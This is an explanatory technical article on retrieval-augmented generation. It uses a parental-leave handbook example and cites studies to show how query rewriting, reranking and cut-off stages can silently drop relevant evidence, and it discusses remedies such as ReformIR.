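# Unmonitored decision points in retrieval-augmented generation: query rewriting, reranking, summarisation and memory selection

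## The stages between a question and an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents in response to a question and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. Organisations often use RAG to build chatbots that answer questions about text no public model was trained on, such as internal policies or product manuals.

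RAG exists because a model's knowledge stops changing when its training ends. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a client's files and yesterday's news as examples of information such a model lacks. Further training could add some of this information, but it tends to damage the model's existing abilities. It also requires access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), which vendors of closed models withhold. A model working from its weights alone also invents answers, and it cannot cite the passage that supports a correct one. RAG keeps the knowledge outside the model, in a collection its owner can edit at any time.

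*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for a system with two parts, a retriever and a language model. The retriever searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words, for the few that best matched a question. The system then joined each of these passages to the question as input for BART, a language model with 400 million parameters. Lewis and colleagues noted that it set records on several question-answering tests without a reranker. Later systems added more stages. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, the manual for a product with a shutdown date of August 26, 2026, described a tool that rewrote the user's query, split complex queries into several searches, searched by keyword and by meaning, and reranked the results before the model answered. In newer "agentic" systems, the language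 model itself decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. Tang and colleagues observe that the stages are the same as before. However, an agent may run them many times for one question, so each of the choices below can recur within a single answer.

Suppose a company handbook has two passages on parental leave, several pages apart. The main rule gives sixteen weeks to staff hired from 2025 onwards, but an exception gives contractors none. Elsewhere the handbook counts contractors as staff, so the main rule on its own would cover them too. Someone asks the company chatbot, "I'm a contractor and I started in 2025. How many weeks of parental leave do I get?" The correct answer is none, because the exception applies.

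### From the question to the context

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into chunks and stores them in an index. Chunk sizes vary a good deal. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) with a small overlap between neighbours, while the default in OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide is 800 tokens with an overlap of 400. In the handbook, the rule and its exception are far enough apart to end up in different chunks under either setting, so later stages handle them separately.

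When the question arrives, the rewriter turns it into one or more search queries. Questions match documents poorly when they contain greetings, half-sentences or references to earlier messages, so the rewriter removes or repairs these. It may also add synonyms, split a compound question into parts, or draft a hypothetical answer and search with that. The contractor's message might become "parental leave weeks contractor hired 2025".

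The embedder then converts the query into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a trained model computes from a text. Training arranges matters so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The file search tool used lists of 256 numbers. The same model has already embedded every chunk in the index, so the search reduces to geometry: treat each list as an arrow from a common origin and find the chunks whose arrows point most nearly the same way as the query's. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows,

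$$\cos(\mathbf{q},\mathbf{d})=\frac{\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\|\mathbf{q}\|\,\|\mathbf{d}\|},$$

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. OpenAI illustrates the gain over keyword search with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 shares no words with the question and still scores 65% on cosine similarity. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the largest overlap in words, 40%, and scores 28%. The score measures resemblance, however. Whether a passage settles the question is a different matter, and a general rule and the exception that overrides it can both resemble the same query.

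The retriever takes the query's embedding and returns the *k* closest chunks, the "top-*k*". Many pipelines also run a keyword search and merge the two lists, because a search by meaning alone can easily miss exact names and reference numbers. At this stage *k* is large. Van Duijn and colleagues set it to 200 in their sample program for a basic pipeline.

The reranker then receives the query and the retrieved chunks and returns the same chunks in a new order. The retriever compared separate embeddings of the query and each chunk, whereas a typical reranker processes the query and a chunk together. This is more accurate but much slower, so designers apply it only to the retriever's shortlist. A cut-off then limits how many chunks are passed on. The sample program keeps 8 of the 200. The file search tool passed on at most 20, within a budget of 16,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which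 is exactly enough for 20 full-sized chunks. For the tool's successor, OpenAI warns that a lower limit on results saves tokens and time but may reduce answer quality.

Even eight chunks can be long and repetitive, and language models make poor use of material in the middle of a long input. Some pipelines therefore add a compressor, which takes the remaining chunks, usually with the question, and shortens them by selecting sentences, deleting words or writing a summary.

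The conversation so far and memories from earlier sessions also reach the model, each by its own route. Once the conversation grows too long, a long-running system replaces it with a summary (compaction). The system saves memories, such as the user's job or preferences, in a memory store, and a recall stage picks the few that seem to matter now. Finally, the generator, the language model that writes the answer, receives a context made up of all this text, its instructions and the question.

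| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriter, *W* | question *q*, history *h* | search query *q′* |
| Embedder, *E* | search query | embedding |
| Retriever, *R* | embedding, index *D* | the *k* closest chunks |
| Reranker, *S* | search query, *k* chunks | the same chunks, reordered |
| Cut-off, *T* | ordered chunks | the first *m* chunks |
| Compressor, *Z* | question, *m* chunks | shorter text *P* |
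| Compaction, *K* | history *h* | shorter history |
| Memory recall, *A* | question, memory store *M* | selected entries |
| Generator, *G* | instructions *i*, question, and the outputs of *Z*, *K* and *A* | answer *a* |

Few pipelines have every stage in the table. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical pipeline with five stages (rewriter, embedder, retriever, reranker, generator) and treats the rewriter and reranker as optional. Designs also differ in whether the reranker uses the user's wording or the rewritten query.

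The sample program chains its functions so that each one works on what the last returned. With the compressor, the history and the memory store added, the whole pipeline becomes a composition of functions:

$$q' = W(q,h), \qquad P = Z\big(q,\;T_m\big(S(q',\,R_k(E(q'),D))\big)\big),$$

$$a = G\big(i,\;q,\;P,\;K(h),\;A(q,M)\big).$$

The index *D* occurs only once, deep inside *P*, and is not an argument of *G*. The handbook can therefore reach the generator only as the text left after retrieval, reranking, the cut-off and compression. Likewise, the memory store can reach it only through *A*. If the exception is missing from *P*, nothing in the generator's input shows whether the handbook never contained it or an earlier stage dropped it.

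The generator can also draw on knowledge from its own training. Lewis and colleagues found that on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test, their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. This knowledge helps with facts about the world, but not with a private leave policy. An agentic system can also search again, but only if the text it already has suggests that something is missing.

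### Scoring what retrieval returns

Researchers have measured search quality for decades, and two scores recur in work on RAG. Both need a test set in which someone has marked which chunks are relevant to each question.

Recall@*k* is the share of the relevant chunks that appear among the first *k* results. It ignores their order. The other score, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results), rewards a ranking for placing relevant chunks near the top. *BEIR*, a widely used collection of 18 search datasets, reports nDCG@10 and recall@100 throughout, according to *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023). In the simplest version, which *LaPraDoR* (2022), a paper on training retrievers, sets out, each result has a label *r* of 1 if it is relevant and 0 if it is not, and

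$$\text{DCG@}K=\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{r_j}{\log_2(j+1)},\qquad \text{nDCG@}K=\frac{\text{DCG@}K}{\text{IDCG@}K}.$$

A relevant chunk scores one point at rank 1 and less the lower it ranks. nDCG divides the sum of these scores by IDCG, the sum for the best possible order, so it runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose an annotator has marked both handbook passages as relevant to the contractor's question, and the reranked list has the main rule at rank 1 and the exception at rank 6. Recall@5 is 1/2 and recall@10 is 2/2. The discounted gain is 1/log₂2 + 1/log₂7, or 1 + 0.356 = 1.356. The best possible order would put the two passages at ranks 1 and 2, for a gain of 1 + 0.631 = 1.631. So nDCG@10 is 1.356/1.631, about 0.83.

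An nDCG@10 of 0.83 is respectable, but if the pipeline passes on only the top five chunks, the generator never receives the exception and the contractor is told "sixteen weeks". If the two passages swap places, with the exception first and the main rule sixth, the generator receives the one sentence that settles the question, yet the score is still 0.83 because both passages have the same relevance label. The score also covers ten results, while the generator receives five. Recall@100 reflects the generator's input even less closely, since a retriever can score a perfect 1 while every relevant chunk ranks below the cut-off. These scores were designed for comparing search engines, and they suit that purpose. They describe a generator's context only when *k* matches the number of chunks passed on, and even then they don't cover the compressor or the memory store.

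### Decision points, and what it means to monitor one

A decision point is a stage that chooses what meaning or text to keep, change or drop before the generator receives it. The rewriter is one, and so are the reranker with its cut-off, the compressor, compaction and memory recall. The retriever is one as well, though it has at least had the scores above to answer to, in testing if not in live use. Any of these choices can turn the contractor's "none" into "sixteen weeks":

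- The rewriter drops "contractor" and searches for "parental leave weeks hired 2025", which brings back the main rule and leaves the exception in the index.
- The reranker puts the exception at rank 6, and a cut-off of five removes it.
- The compressor condenses both passages to "Staff hired from 2025 receive sixteen weeks of parental leave", and the exception is lost in the summary.
- The contractor asks without restating their status, and the recall stage supplies a stale entry, saved during an earlier job, according to which the user is an employee, so the exception appears not to apply.

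In each case the context fully supports the answer, so a faithfulness check, which compares the answer only with that context, would pass it. The chatbot could even cite the correct page of the handbook. In the first three cases, a cautious generator might decline to give a definite answer because the word "contractor" appears in the question but not in the passages. But it doesn't have to, since the main rule as written covers contractors. No stage reports an error either, because the rewriter returned a well-formed query, the reranker returned a properly sorted list, and the software ran as its developers intended.

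A decision point is unmonitored if no person or program compares its output with what that output should have preserved. Developers can still log all of the output, and van Duijn and colleagues recommend logging queries, retrieved documents and document versions for later debugging. But a log containing the rewritten query "parental leave weeks hired 2025" does not show whether a condition has gone missing. Someone has to compare the query with the original message to find out. Naveed and colleagues, who found at least one faulty stage in 37% of the 1,500 runs they studied, make the same point about existing pipeline-tracing tools, which record each call but leave the analysis to the developer. Some larger platforms also rate retrieval and answers automatically, but they rate each stage separately and do not determine which one caused a fault.

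When a developer turns on query rewriting in OpenAI's retrieval service, the service returns the rewritten query in its own field beside the results. One of the three sample rewrites in the documentation turns "What are the safety regulations for transporting hazardous materials?" into "safety regulations for hazardous materials", dropping the word "transporting". This may be harmless, since a search on the shorter query could still return the transport rules near the top. But in a collection with more rules for storage than for transport, it may push the right passage below the cut-off. The rewritten query is the same in both cases, so a developer can't tell from that field alone whether the rewrite did any harm.

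A minimum relevance score does not guard against the ranker's mistakes either, because the ranker assigns the scores. The service lets developers set this minimum, but according to its documentation, a high setting may exclude useful chunks. Monitoring needs a standard from outside the stage being monitored. A rewritten query should be checked against the conditions in the user's question, compressed text against the full passages, and a memory entry against the user's present circumstances.

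Applying such a standard takes extra work, which is probably the main reason so few pipelines have one. Tang and colleagues write that errors in query rewriting, and in the related choice of whether and how much to search, can't be detected from within either step. A bad decision still returns an answer, only a weaker one, with no trace of where the loss occurred. They argue that finding out whether the decision was wrong requires running the alternative. For the contractor's question, that would mean searching again with the original wording and comparing the two sets of results.

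## Rewriting the query

The alternative that Tang and colleagues call for is easy to run in a test, because annotators have already marked the relevant documents. Several recent experiments do this, with mixed results. The same kind of change to a query can move the evidence for one question to the top of the list and push the evidence for another question off the list.

Rewriters exist because people and documents often use different words. *Read the Docs Before Rewriting* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question that mentions "my wife and I" and a company called SUMEC, when the regulation that answers it uses "immediate family members" and "State-controlled Mixed Ownership Enterprises". A search on the asker's words has little to match, and a useful rewrite depends on knowing how regulators write.

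### The main forms of rewriting

The simplest form is paraphrase. A language model receives the query with an instruction to reword it for search, and sees nothing else.

In a conversation, the rewriter also has to restore what the user leaves unsaid. If the contractor from the handbook example follows up with "And if I switch to a permanent contract?", the rewriter has to add parental leave and the start date from the history, because the message mentions neither. Some systems also draw on what the user did earlier. *WeFair* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewriter in WeChat's short-video search, which handles more than 100 million queries a day. One user, who had been looking at material from the chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*, typed "anggwe". The rewriter changed this to "angew", and research videos replaced results for Engwe, an e-bike brand, in the top two places.

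Expansion keeps the query and adds terms to it. An older method, pseudo-relevance feedback, searches once, treats the top results as relevant, and adds words from them to the query for a second search. If the first results are poor, the added words can make the second set even less relevant.

Some questions have to be split into several queries. To find out which of two films has the older director, a system must identify each director and then look up both birth dates. An agentic system usually writes these sub-queries one at a time, reading the results of each before writing the next. Other systems write several versions of the whole question, search with each in parallel and merge the lists. A common way to merge them is reciprocal rank fusion, which gives a document points for every list it appears in, with more points for a higher rank, and weights all the queries equally, including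 bad ones.

In OpenAI's service, the rewritten query goes to the developer, so the person asking may never see it.

The last form searches with a made-up answer. In HyDE, short for "hypothetical document embeddings", a language model writes a passage that could answer the question, and the retriever looks for real passages that resemble it. The idea is that an answer looks more like other answers than a question does. With a single draft *d* and an embedding model *g*, the search uses the average of two embeddings:

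$$\mathbf{v}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big(g(q)+g(d)\big).$$

A related method, Query2doc, serves keyword search. It joins the draft to several copies of the question,

$$q^{+}=\text{concat}(q\times n,\;d),$$

because the draft is much longer and would otherwise swamp the question's own words. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, use five copies.

Any of these forms can run on a general-purpose model, but a developer can also train a rewriter for the job. Ma and colleagues did so with reinforcement learning in 2023. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the pipeline is a shorter version of the composition given earlier, except that the rewriter can return a set of queries, *Q\**:

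$$Q^{*}=W(q),\qquad P=R(Q^{*}),\qquad a=G(q\circ P).$$

The symbol ∘ means that the question and the passages are joined into one input.

### What a rewrite can get wrong

The first and last of the six examples below are hypothetical and use the handbook again. The other four are real. Three come from *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (Kotte, 2026), and the film example comes from *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026). A score of 0 means that no relevant document appeared in the first ten results.

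| Error | The user's need | Rewritten query | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped constraint | Parental leave for a contractor hired in 2025 | "parental leave weeks hired 2025" | The exception for contractors stays in the index |
| Added constraint | "How does 'taking over payments' work?", about personal finance | The same question with "in e-commerce platforms" added | nDCG@10 falls from 0.83 to 0 |
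| Swapped entity | Birth year of the director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years* | "giuliano carnimeo birth year" | The search concerns a man who did not direct the film |
| Narrowed scope | "Tax: 1099 paper form" | "Form 1099-NEC tax filing instructions" | The relevant page covers 1099 forms in general; nDCG@10 falls from 0.63 to 0 |
| Terminology drift | How to "transfer" stock into a Roth IRA, a US retirement account | How to "rollover" stock into one | The relevant document only ever uses "transfer"; nDCG@10 falls from 1 to 0 |
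| Invented fact | Parental leave for a contractor | A HyDE draft: "Contractors receive twelve weeks of parental leave" | The search moves towards passages that grant leave |

Every rewritten query in the table is fluent, and most look reasonable on their own.

Ren and colleagues call such an error hallucination if the rewrite adds something that neither the query nor the user's history supports. They call it intent drift if the history supports the change but it isn't what the user wants now. In their example, a user searches for "crepe cake" hoping to watch people eat one, and the rewriter steers the search towards recipes.

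The same rewrite can match what one person wants and drift from what another wants. A user who had watched several employers' hiring notices searched for Hangzhou Foreign Languages School, and the rewriter added "recruitment" to the query. Ren and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it probably was. But a parent who had watched the same notices might have preferred the exam results and enrolment advice that the comparison system returned.

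Drift was also roughly two to five times as common as hallucination in all fourteen systems compared. On queries that needed a rewrite, an earlier WeChat rewriter with two billion parameters drifted in 16.45% of cases and hallucinated in 6.39%. For the new rewriter at the same size, the rates were 5.36% and 2.43%. A check that only tests whether each added word has some basis in the user's history would therefore miss most of these errors. The language model that judged the rewrites was also given the user's later rephrasing of the search, which is not available to a live check.

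### Paraphrasing on three collections

Kotte tested plain paraphrase on three collections from the BEIR benchmark. FiQA has 57,000 documents and 648 test queries about finance, which already use much of the documents' vocabulary. SciFact has 5,000 documents and uses 300 expert-written scientific claims as queries. TREC-COVID has 171,000 documents, from a field that used various names for the virus, and only 50 queries.

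A small language model, Ministral 8B, rewrote each query once without seeing any search results. Its instruction, similar to those common in commercial systems, was to keep the intent, improve the clarity and add relevant context. Two embedding retrievers with 110 million parameters each, MPNet and BGE, then searched with the original and rewritten queries. Kotte repeated the comparison after briefly training each retriever on FiQA questions. The table gives nDCG@10 before and after rewriting.

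| Retriever | FiQA | SciFact | TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | 0.500 → 0.448 (−10.3%) | 0.656 → 0.655 (−0.1%) | 0.513 → 0.559 (+8.9%) |
| BGE | 0.391 → 0.357 (−8.7%) | 0.738 → 0.753 (+2.1%) | 0.672 → 0.683 (+1.7%) |
| MPNet, trained on FiQA | 0.507 → 0.452 (−10.9%) | 0.658 → 0.659 (+0.1%) | 0.509 → 0.563 (+10.6%) |
| BGE, trained on FiQA | 0.408 → 0.383 (−6.1%) | 0.742 → 0.734 (−1.1%) | 0.722 → 0.717 (−0.7%) |
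| Mean change | −9.0% | +0.3% | +5.1% |

The loss on FiQA is well supported, because it appears in every row. Recall@10 also fell by 9.4%, so relevant documents were dropping out of the top ten. With GPT-4o-mini as the rewriter, MPNet still lost 7.7%. The gain on TREC-COVID is less certain, because it comes from 50 queries and isn't statistically significant after Kotte corrects for testing three collections.

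Average scores also don't show how often rewriting changes the results of individual queries. With the untrained MPNet retriever, rewriting lowered the scores of 225 of the 648 FiQA queries (34.7%), raised those of 122 (18.8%) and left 301 (46.5%) about the same.

The rewriter dropped at least one of the user's words and added another in 96.0% of the queries that got worse, 95.9% of those that improved and 95.3% of those that didn't change, so replacing words can't by itself explain the damage. Kotte argues that the effect depends on whether the new words are closer to the documents' vocabulary or further from it. Changing "transfer" to "rollover" moved the query away from the relevant document's wording. On TREC-COVID, the rewriter changed "2019-nCOV" to "COVID-19", the name most of the papers use, and the query's score rose from 0.32 to 0.87.

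Kotte measures direction in two ways. The vocabulary overlap ratio (VOR) is the share of a query's distinct words that occur anywhere in its relevant documents. The corpus term frequency ratio (CTF) compares how common the new word is in the whole collection with how common the old one was:

$$\text{VOR}=\frac{|\text{words in query}\,\cap\,\text{words in relevant documents}|}{|\text{words in query}|},\qquad \text{CTF}=\frac{\text{freq}(t_{\text{new}})}{\text{freq}(t_{\text{old}})}.$$

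On FiQA, rewriting lowered the average overlap from 0.564 to 0.550, a small but statistically significant drop. Replacements had a median CTF of 1.68 in the queries that improved and 1.01 in the queries that got worse, where the new words were about as common as the old ones.

These measures support the argument less firmly than the examples do. On FiQA, queries whose scores did not change had a median CTF of 1.53, close to that of the improved ones. On TREC-COVID, the mean CTF was 1,153 for improved queries and 2.7 for worsened ones, but a few huge shifts such as "COVID-19" account for most of that gap. The medians were 2.54 and 1.99, and queries with unchanged scores had the highest median, 2.81. Kotte also trained a simple classifier to predict harm from the change in overlap, the share of new words and the change in length. On FiQA it had an AUC (the chance of ranking a randomly chosen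 harmed query above an unharmed one) of 0.593, where guessing scores 0.5. Direction therefore explains the striking cases well but poorly predicts whether a particular rewrite will do harm.

### Who gains from rewriting

The effect of rewriting a query depends heavily on the retriever. Killingback and Zamani (2025), in *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks*, tested nine retrievers on eight tasks whose queries combine several requirements. In one task, the retriever has to find clinical trials that suit a patient's medical history; in another, the query is a legal question that applies to only one US state. Gemma-3 27B, a language model much larger than any of the retrievers, rewrote the queries as either an answer, a document containing the answer, or an answer with all the reasoning behind it.

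The best retriever, GTE Qwen 7B, had an average nDCG@10 of 0.346 on the original queries, and all three techniques lowered it. The eight weaker retrievers each gained from at least one technique, but only the weakest four improved in recall@1000. Killingback and Zamani suggest that a strong retriever already makes the connections that a rewrite is meant to supply, so the extra text only adds noise.

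Part of the loss may instead come from the instructions that some retrievers, including GTE Qwen 7B, accept along with the query. Killingback and Zamani wrote a separate instruction for each task for the original queries, but used a single generic instruction per technique for the rewritten ones. They also found that task-specific instructions improve results, so the strongest retriever may have lost some of its advantage with the generic ones.

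Keyword search can gain the most from query rewriting, since it can't match words that aren't in the query. *When More Reformulations Hurt* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2026) used BM25, the standard formula for keyword search, on a set of web questions from 2019. With the reranker unchanged, Query2doc raised recall@50 from 0.389 to 0.502, a far larger effect than any in Kotte's table.

The case for rewriting is even stronger for conversational questions, although these experiments don't measure it. A follow-up such as "And if I switch to a permanent contract?" doesn't name the topic of the search, and a better retriever can't supply it. Kotte expects rewriting to help most with such messy queries but tested only well-formed ones. His FiQA result is good evidence against rewriting clear questions about finance, but not against resolving a pronoun.

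### Does a hypothetical answer have to be hypothetical?

HyDE relies on the idea that the draft answer can be wrong and still lead to the right passages. Yoon and colleagues question whether tests of the method show this. Many of the standard tests use Wikipedia or other public text, which language models were probably trained on. If so, the draft may reproduce the target passage, a problem Yoon and colleagues call knowledge leakage.

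They examined it with three collections of fact-checking claims: FEVER, SciFact and AVeriTeC. Seven language models wrote drafts for the claims, and GPT-4o-mini compared each sentence of a draft with the evidence annotators had chosen. A claim counted as "matched" if at least one sentence in its draft followed from the evidence and did more than repeat the claim. Between 27.6% and 83.5% of claims were matched, depending on the model, method and collection.

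HyDE with GPT-4o-mini raised recall@5 on FEVER from 26.8% to 37.3%. Recall was 40.0% for matched claims but only 23.4% for unmatched ones, lower than the average without expansion. The pattern was the same on SciFact, where recall rose from 55.1% to 61.2% overall, with 68.4% for matched claims and 50.8% for unmatched ones. Results for the other models and for Query2doc were similar, with a few exceptions. Yoon and colleagues conclude that expansion helped consistently only when the draft contained information from the evidence.

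However, the figure without expansion is an average over all claims, while the unmatched claims are a selected group. They may be the obscure ones, whose evidence is hard to find with or without HyDE. Showing that expansion did nothing for them would require their score without expansion. An entailed sentence also doesn't prove memorisation, since a model can infer or guess something true.

Even so, the result is a reason for caution about using HyDE on private documents. The company handbook is not in any model's training data, so a draft about contractors' leave will follow what is typical of other employers. Most leave policies grant leave, but the contractor needs to find the exception that denies it. A draft might still help by supplying the usual vocabulary of such policies, but a gain measured on Wikipedia gives little idea of how much.

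### Drift across a chain of searches

When an agent writes its own sub-queries, a small change early on can alter every later search. Jang and colleagues tested this in adaptive RAG systems, in which the language model decides when to search. Twelve annotators reworded 600 questions from six question-answering datasets, producing two new versions of each question. On a dataset whose questions need facts from several articles, the Search-o1 system, with the model QwQ-32B and an embedding retriever, correctly answered 59.2% of the original questions and 43.4% of the reworded ones.

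One of their examples shows how this happens. The original question asks which of two films, *The Adventures of Priscilla, Queen of the Desert* and *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, had the director who was born earlier. The original and reworded questions led to almost identical sub-queries for the first two searches. On the third, the original led to a search for the birth year of the director of *Harvest*, while the reworded version led to a search that omitted "birth year" and found none of the needed evidence. The reworded question's fourth search added the word "korean", although the film is Ethiopian, and also failed. The original question's fourth search, the one for Giuliano Carnimeo, was no more sensible, but it counted as a success because the results happened to include a supporting document.

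In this example, drift began at the third hop. The wider results also suggest drift, but they don't identify a particular hop where it starts. With another system, DRAGIN, sub-queries became steadily less similar to those for the original question, and searches missed the needed documents more often. For Search-o1 on the annotators' versions, similarity and failed searches had a moderate rank correlation of −0.35. A correlation can't establish that drift caused the failures, although Jang and colleagues describe it as the cause. Later searches may also fail more often because they depend on what the earlier ones found.

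The annotators also sometimes changed a question's meaning. Their version of the film question asks "who was born first", which calls for a person, while the original asks for a film. Answers are scored against the original reference answer, so a system that correctly named the director could still be marked wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from cases like this. But real users also phrase questions loosely, and in these systems the model builds on that wording without checking whether its third sub-query still helps answer the question.

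### Remedies

A stricter instruction is the easiest remedy, but only a partial one. When Kotte told the rewriter to keep every technical term, name, number and acronym and to add no new conditions, the share of FiQA queries that got worse fell from 35.3% to 23.6%. (The 35.3% also counts drops too small to be included in the 34.7% above.) An instruction to expand freely raised the share to 42.4%.

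Another option is to rewrite only when it helps. Kotte simulated this with the harm classifier, using the original query whenever the predicted risk was high. Averaged over the three collections, nDCG@10 was 0.556 with no rewriting, 0.554 with constant rewriting and 0.563 with the classifier, and the improvement over no rewriting wasn't statistically significant. The test was also optimistic, because the classifier used the overlap with the relevant documents, which a live system wouldn't have. Rewriting only the TREC-COVID queries scored higher, at 0.572, but Kotte chose that rule after seeing the results. Perfect choices for every query would have scored 0.604, a modest gain of 0.048 over no rewriting.

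WeChat's rewriter can leave a query unchanged by outputting a special marker in place of a new query, and in live use it does so for 57.74% of queries. In offline tests, it correctly identified only 53.35% of the queries that needed no change, so it rewrote almost half of them unnecessarily. The earlier rewriter of the same size identified 10.04%. In a ten-day live trial against that earlier rewriter, the new one raised the click-through rate by 2.951% and lowered the rate at which people retyped their searches by 2.350%. Because the trial compared two rewriters, it doesn't show what rewriting adds over leaving queries alone.

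The same system searches with both the original query and the rewrite. If the rewriter's confidence that no change is needed is high enough, the ranking uses only the original query. Otherwise, it combines relevance to both. Keeping the original query protects against a rewrite that finds nothing useful, but the rewrite can still affect the ranking. One user who searched for "education account" wanted to return to the video account of a particular city's education bureau. The comparison system ranked that account's videos first and second. After the query was rewritten to "Education Bureau video account", the top results covered other places, and the right account did not appear in the first six.

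To address the vocabulary gap, Wang and colleagues continued training a seven-billion-parameter model on the documents it would later search, then fine-tuned it on sample rewrites. With this rewriter, the pipeline answered 62.2% of the questions correctly on a professional exam in China's securities industry, enough to pass. Four general rewriters built on the same model, including that of Ma and colleagues, scored between 38.1% and 44.4%. The best system with no rewriter scored 50.3%, but the systems without a rewriter used different retrievers, so this comparison isn't exact. With GPT-4o as the rewriter, given only a few examples, the score was 61.7%, which suggests that the training mainly lets a small model rewrite queries about as well as a large one. On general questions, the trained rewriter did slightly worse than the best system without rewriting.

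Training the retriever on the domain avoids rewriting. In Kotte's experiment, it raised FiQA scores by 1.4% for MPNet and 4.3% for BGE. This training requires questions paired with relevant documents, or a substitute such as users' clicks, and a new chatbot may have neither.

The most developed remedy checks what each rewrite brings back. V and colleagues call their method ReformIR. The system writes several versions of the question, runs a keyword search with each, and pools the results with those of the original query. It then estimates the value of each document *d* from a list of scores,

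$$\mathbf{x}_d=\big(\text{BM25}(q_1,d),\,\ldots,\,\text{BM25}(q_m,d),\,\text{BM25}(q,d),\,\text{RM3}(q^{\dagger},d)\big),\qquad s(d)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_d.$$

Each rewrite *qᵢ* has its own weight in **w**, as does the original question *q*. The last score measures how well the document matches *q*†, the question with added words from documents that have already rated well. The weights start at random. The system picks the documents with the highest estimates and passes them to a reranker, which gives each one a score ψ(*q*,*d*) for its relevance to the original question. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error,

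$$\sum_{d}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\psi(q,d)-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_d\big)^2,$$

and picks the next batch, until it has used up its budget of 50 or 100 documents. A rewrite whose documents keep getting poor ratings loses weight, so the system stops favouring its results.

V and colleagues paired ReformIR with GenQR, a method that paraphrases the question several times. On web questions from 2021, searching with the original question alone gave a recall@50 of 0.242. GenQR with five paraphrases scored 0.224, and adding ReformIR raised this to 0.299. The gain from ReformIR grew with the number of paraphrases. On the 2019 questions, GenQR's recall fell as the number went from 3 to 50 and ended below that of the original question, but with ReformIR it stayed high.

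Of these remedies, ReformIR comes closest to monitoring the rewriter, because it evaluates each rewrite's results against a standard the rewriter didn't produce. It still depends on the reranker's accuracy and on an original question that makes sense by itself. If the contractor asks "And if I switch to a permanent contract?", a reranker given only those words has little to compare the documents with. The system would first have to add the missing topic from the conversation, and the resulting question would itself be a rewrite that something else would need to check.

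## Reranking passages and cutting off the list

ReformIR relies on a reranker to score the passages that each rewritten query retrieves. In an ordinary pipeline, the reranker's scores also determine which passages remain after the cut-off.

### Scoring one chunk or a whole list

The most common kind of reranker is a cross-encoder. The program joins the question and one chunk into a single text and runs a language model over it. Each word of the question can affect how the model represents each word of the chunk, so the model can match the "contractor" in the question with the "contractors" in a rule. The model's last layer outputs a single relevance score. The program repeats this for every chunk and sorts the chunks by score.

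Larger language models can do the same job by answering a yes-or-no question about relevance. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search systems, counts both kinds as rerankers. *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) describes how one of them, Qwen3-Reranker, bases its score on the probability of "yes" against "no" as the model's next word:

$$s(q,d)=\frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{no}}}}.$$

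Here *z* is the raw score that the model gives each word. If "yes" is ahead by 2, the chunk scores 0.88.

Both methods score each chunk separately, so neither can take into account that one chunk states an exception to another. A listwise reranker can, at least in principle. Its prompt contains the question and all the chunks, numbered, and the model writes out the numbers in order of relevance. This takes time because the model produces output tokens one after another. According to *ResRank* (2026), ranking *n* passages typically requires *n* to 4.5*n* output tokens, or 50 to 225 for 50 passages. Some newer rerankers score the chunks without writing out a ranking. Among those tested in *Re$^3$Rank*, jina-reranker-v3.5 scores 50 chunks in a single run, while GroupRank scores them in groups of ten, shuffles them, scores them again and averages the results.

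### From a score to a place in the context

Suppose a reranker scores five handbook chunks for the contractor's question, and the pipeline passes on three. The scores are invented.

| Rank | Chunk | Score | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Staff hired from 2025 onwards receive sixteen weeks of parental leave." | 0.94 | Yes |
| 2 | "Apply for parental leave at least eight weeks before it starts." | 0.81 | Yes |
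| 3 | "Staff on parental leave keep their pension contributions." | 0.78 | Yes |
| 4 | "Contractors are not entitled to leave under section 4." | 0.77 | No |
| 5 | "Contractors submit invoices on the last Friday of the month." | 0.22 | No |

The cutoff keeps the general rule but drops its exception. The exception could easily score slightly lower because it refers to parental leave only as "leave under section 4".

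The cut-off takes no account of how close the scores are. The gap of 0.13 between the first two chunks affects only their order. The gap of 0.01 between the third and fourth can determine whether the answer is "sixteen weeks" or "none", and a slight change to the question's wording could close that gap.

Other kinds of cut-off are just as abrupt but fall at different points in the list. A minimum score of 0.75 would keep the exception, while a minimum of 0.8 would remove both it and the chunk on pensions. With a token limit, length matters too. In one experiment in *When Rerankers Work Together*, Chen, Hou and Rui (2026) fill a token budget from the top of the ranking, skip any piece of text that doesn't fit, and continue down the list. Under that rule, a long exception can be left out while a shorter, less relevant chunk is included.

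### When reranking helps

Reranking can help a lot when there is room for very little text. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Less is More for RAG*, tested reranking with a small cross-encoder on five question-answering datasets, using BM25 keyword search over Wikipedia and Qwen2.5-7B as the generator. They scored answers by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1. When the generator received only the top passage, the cross-encoder raised the average F1 from 0.221 to 0.274, a gain of 24%. Giving the generator five passages in BM25's order produced an only slightly higher F1, 0.288, and used almost four times as many input tokens.

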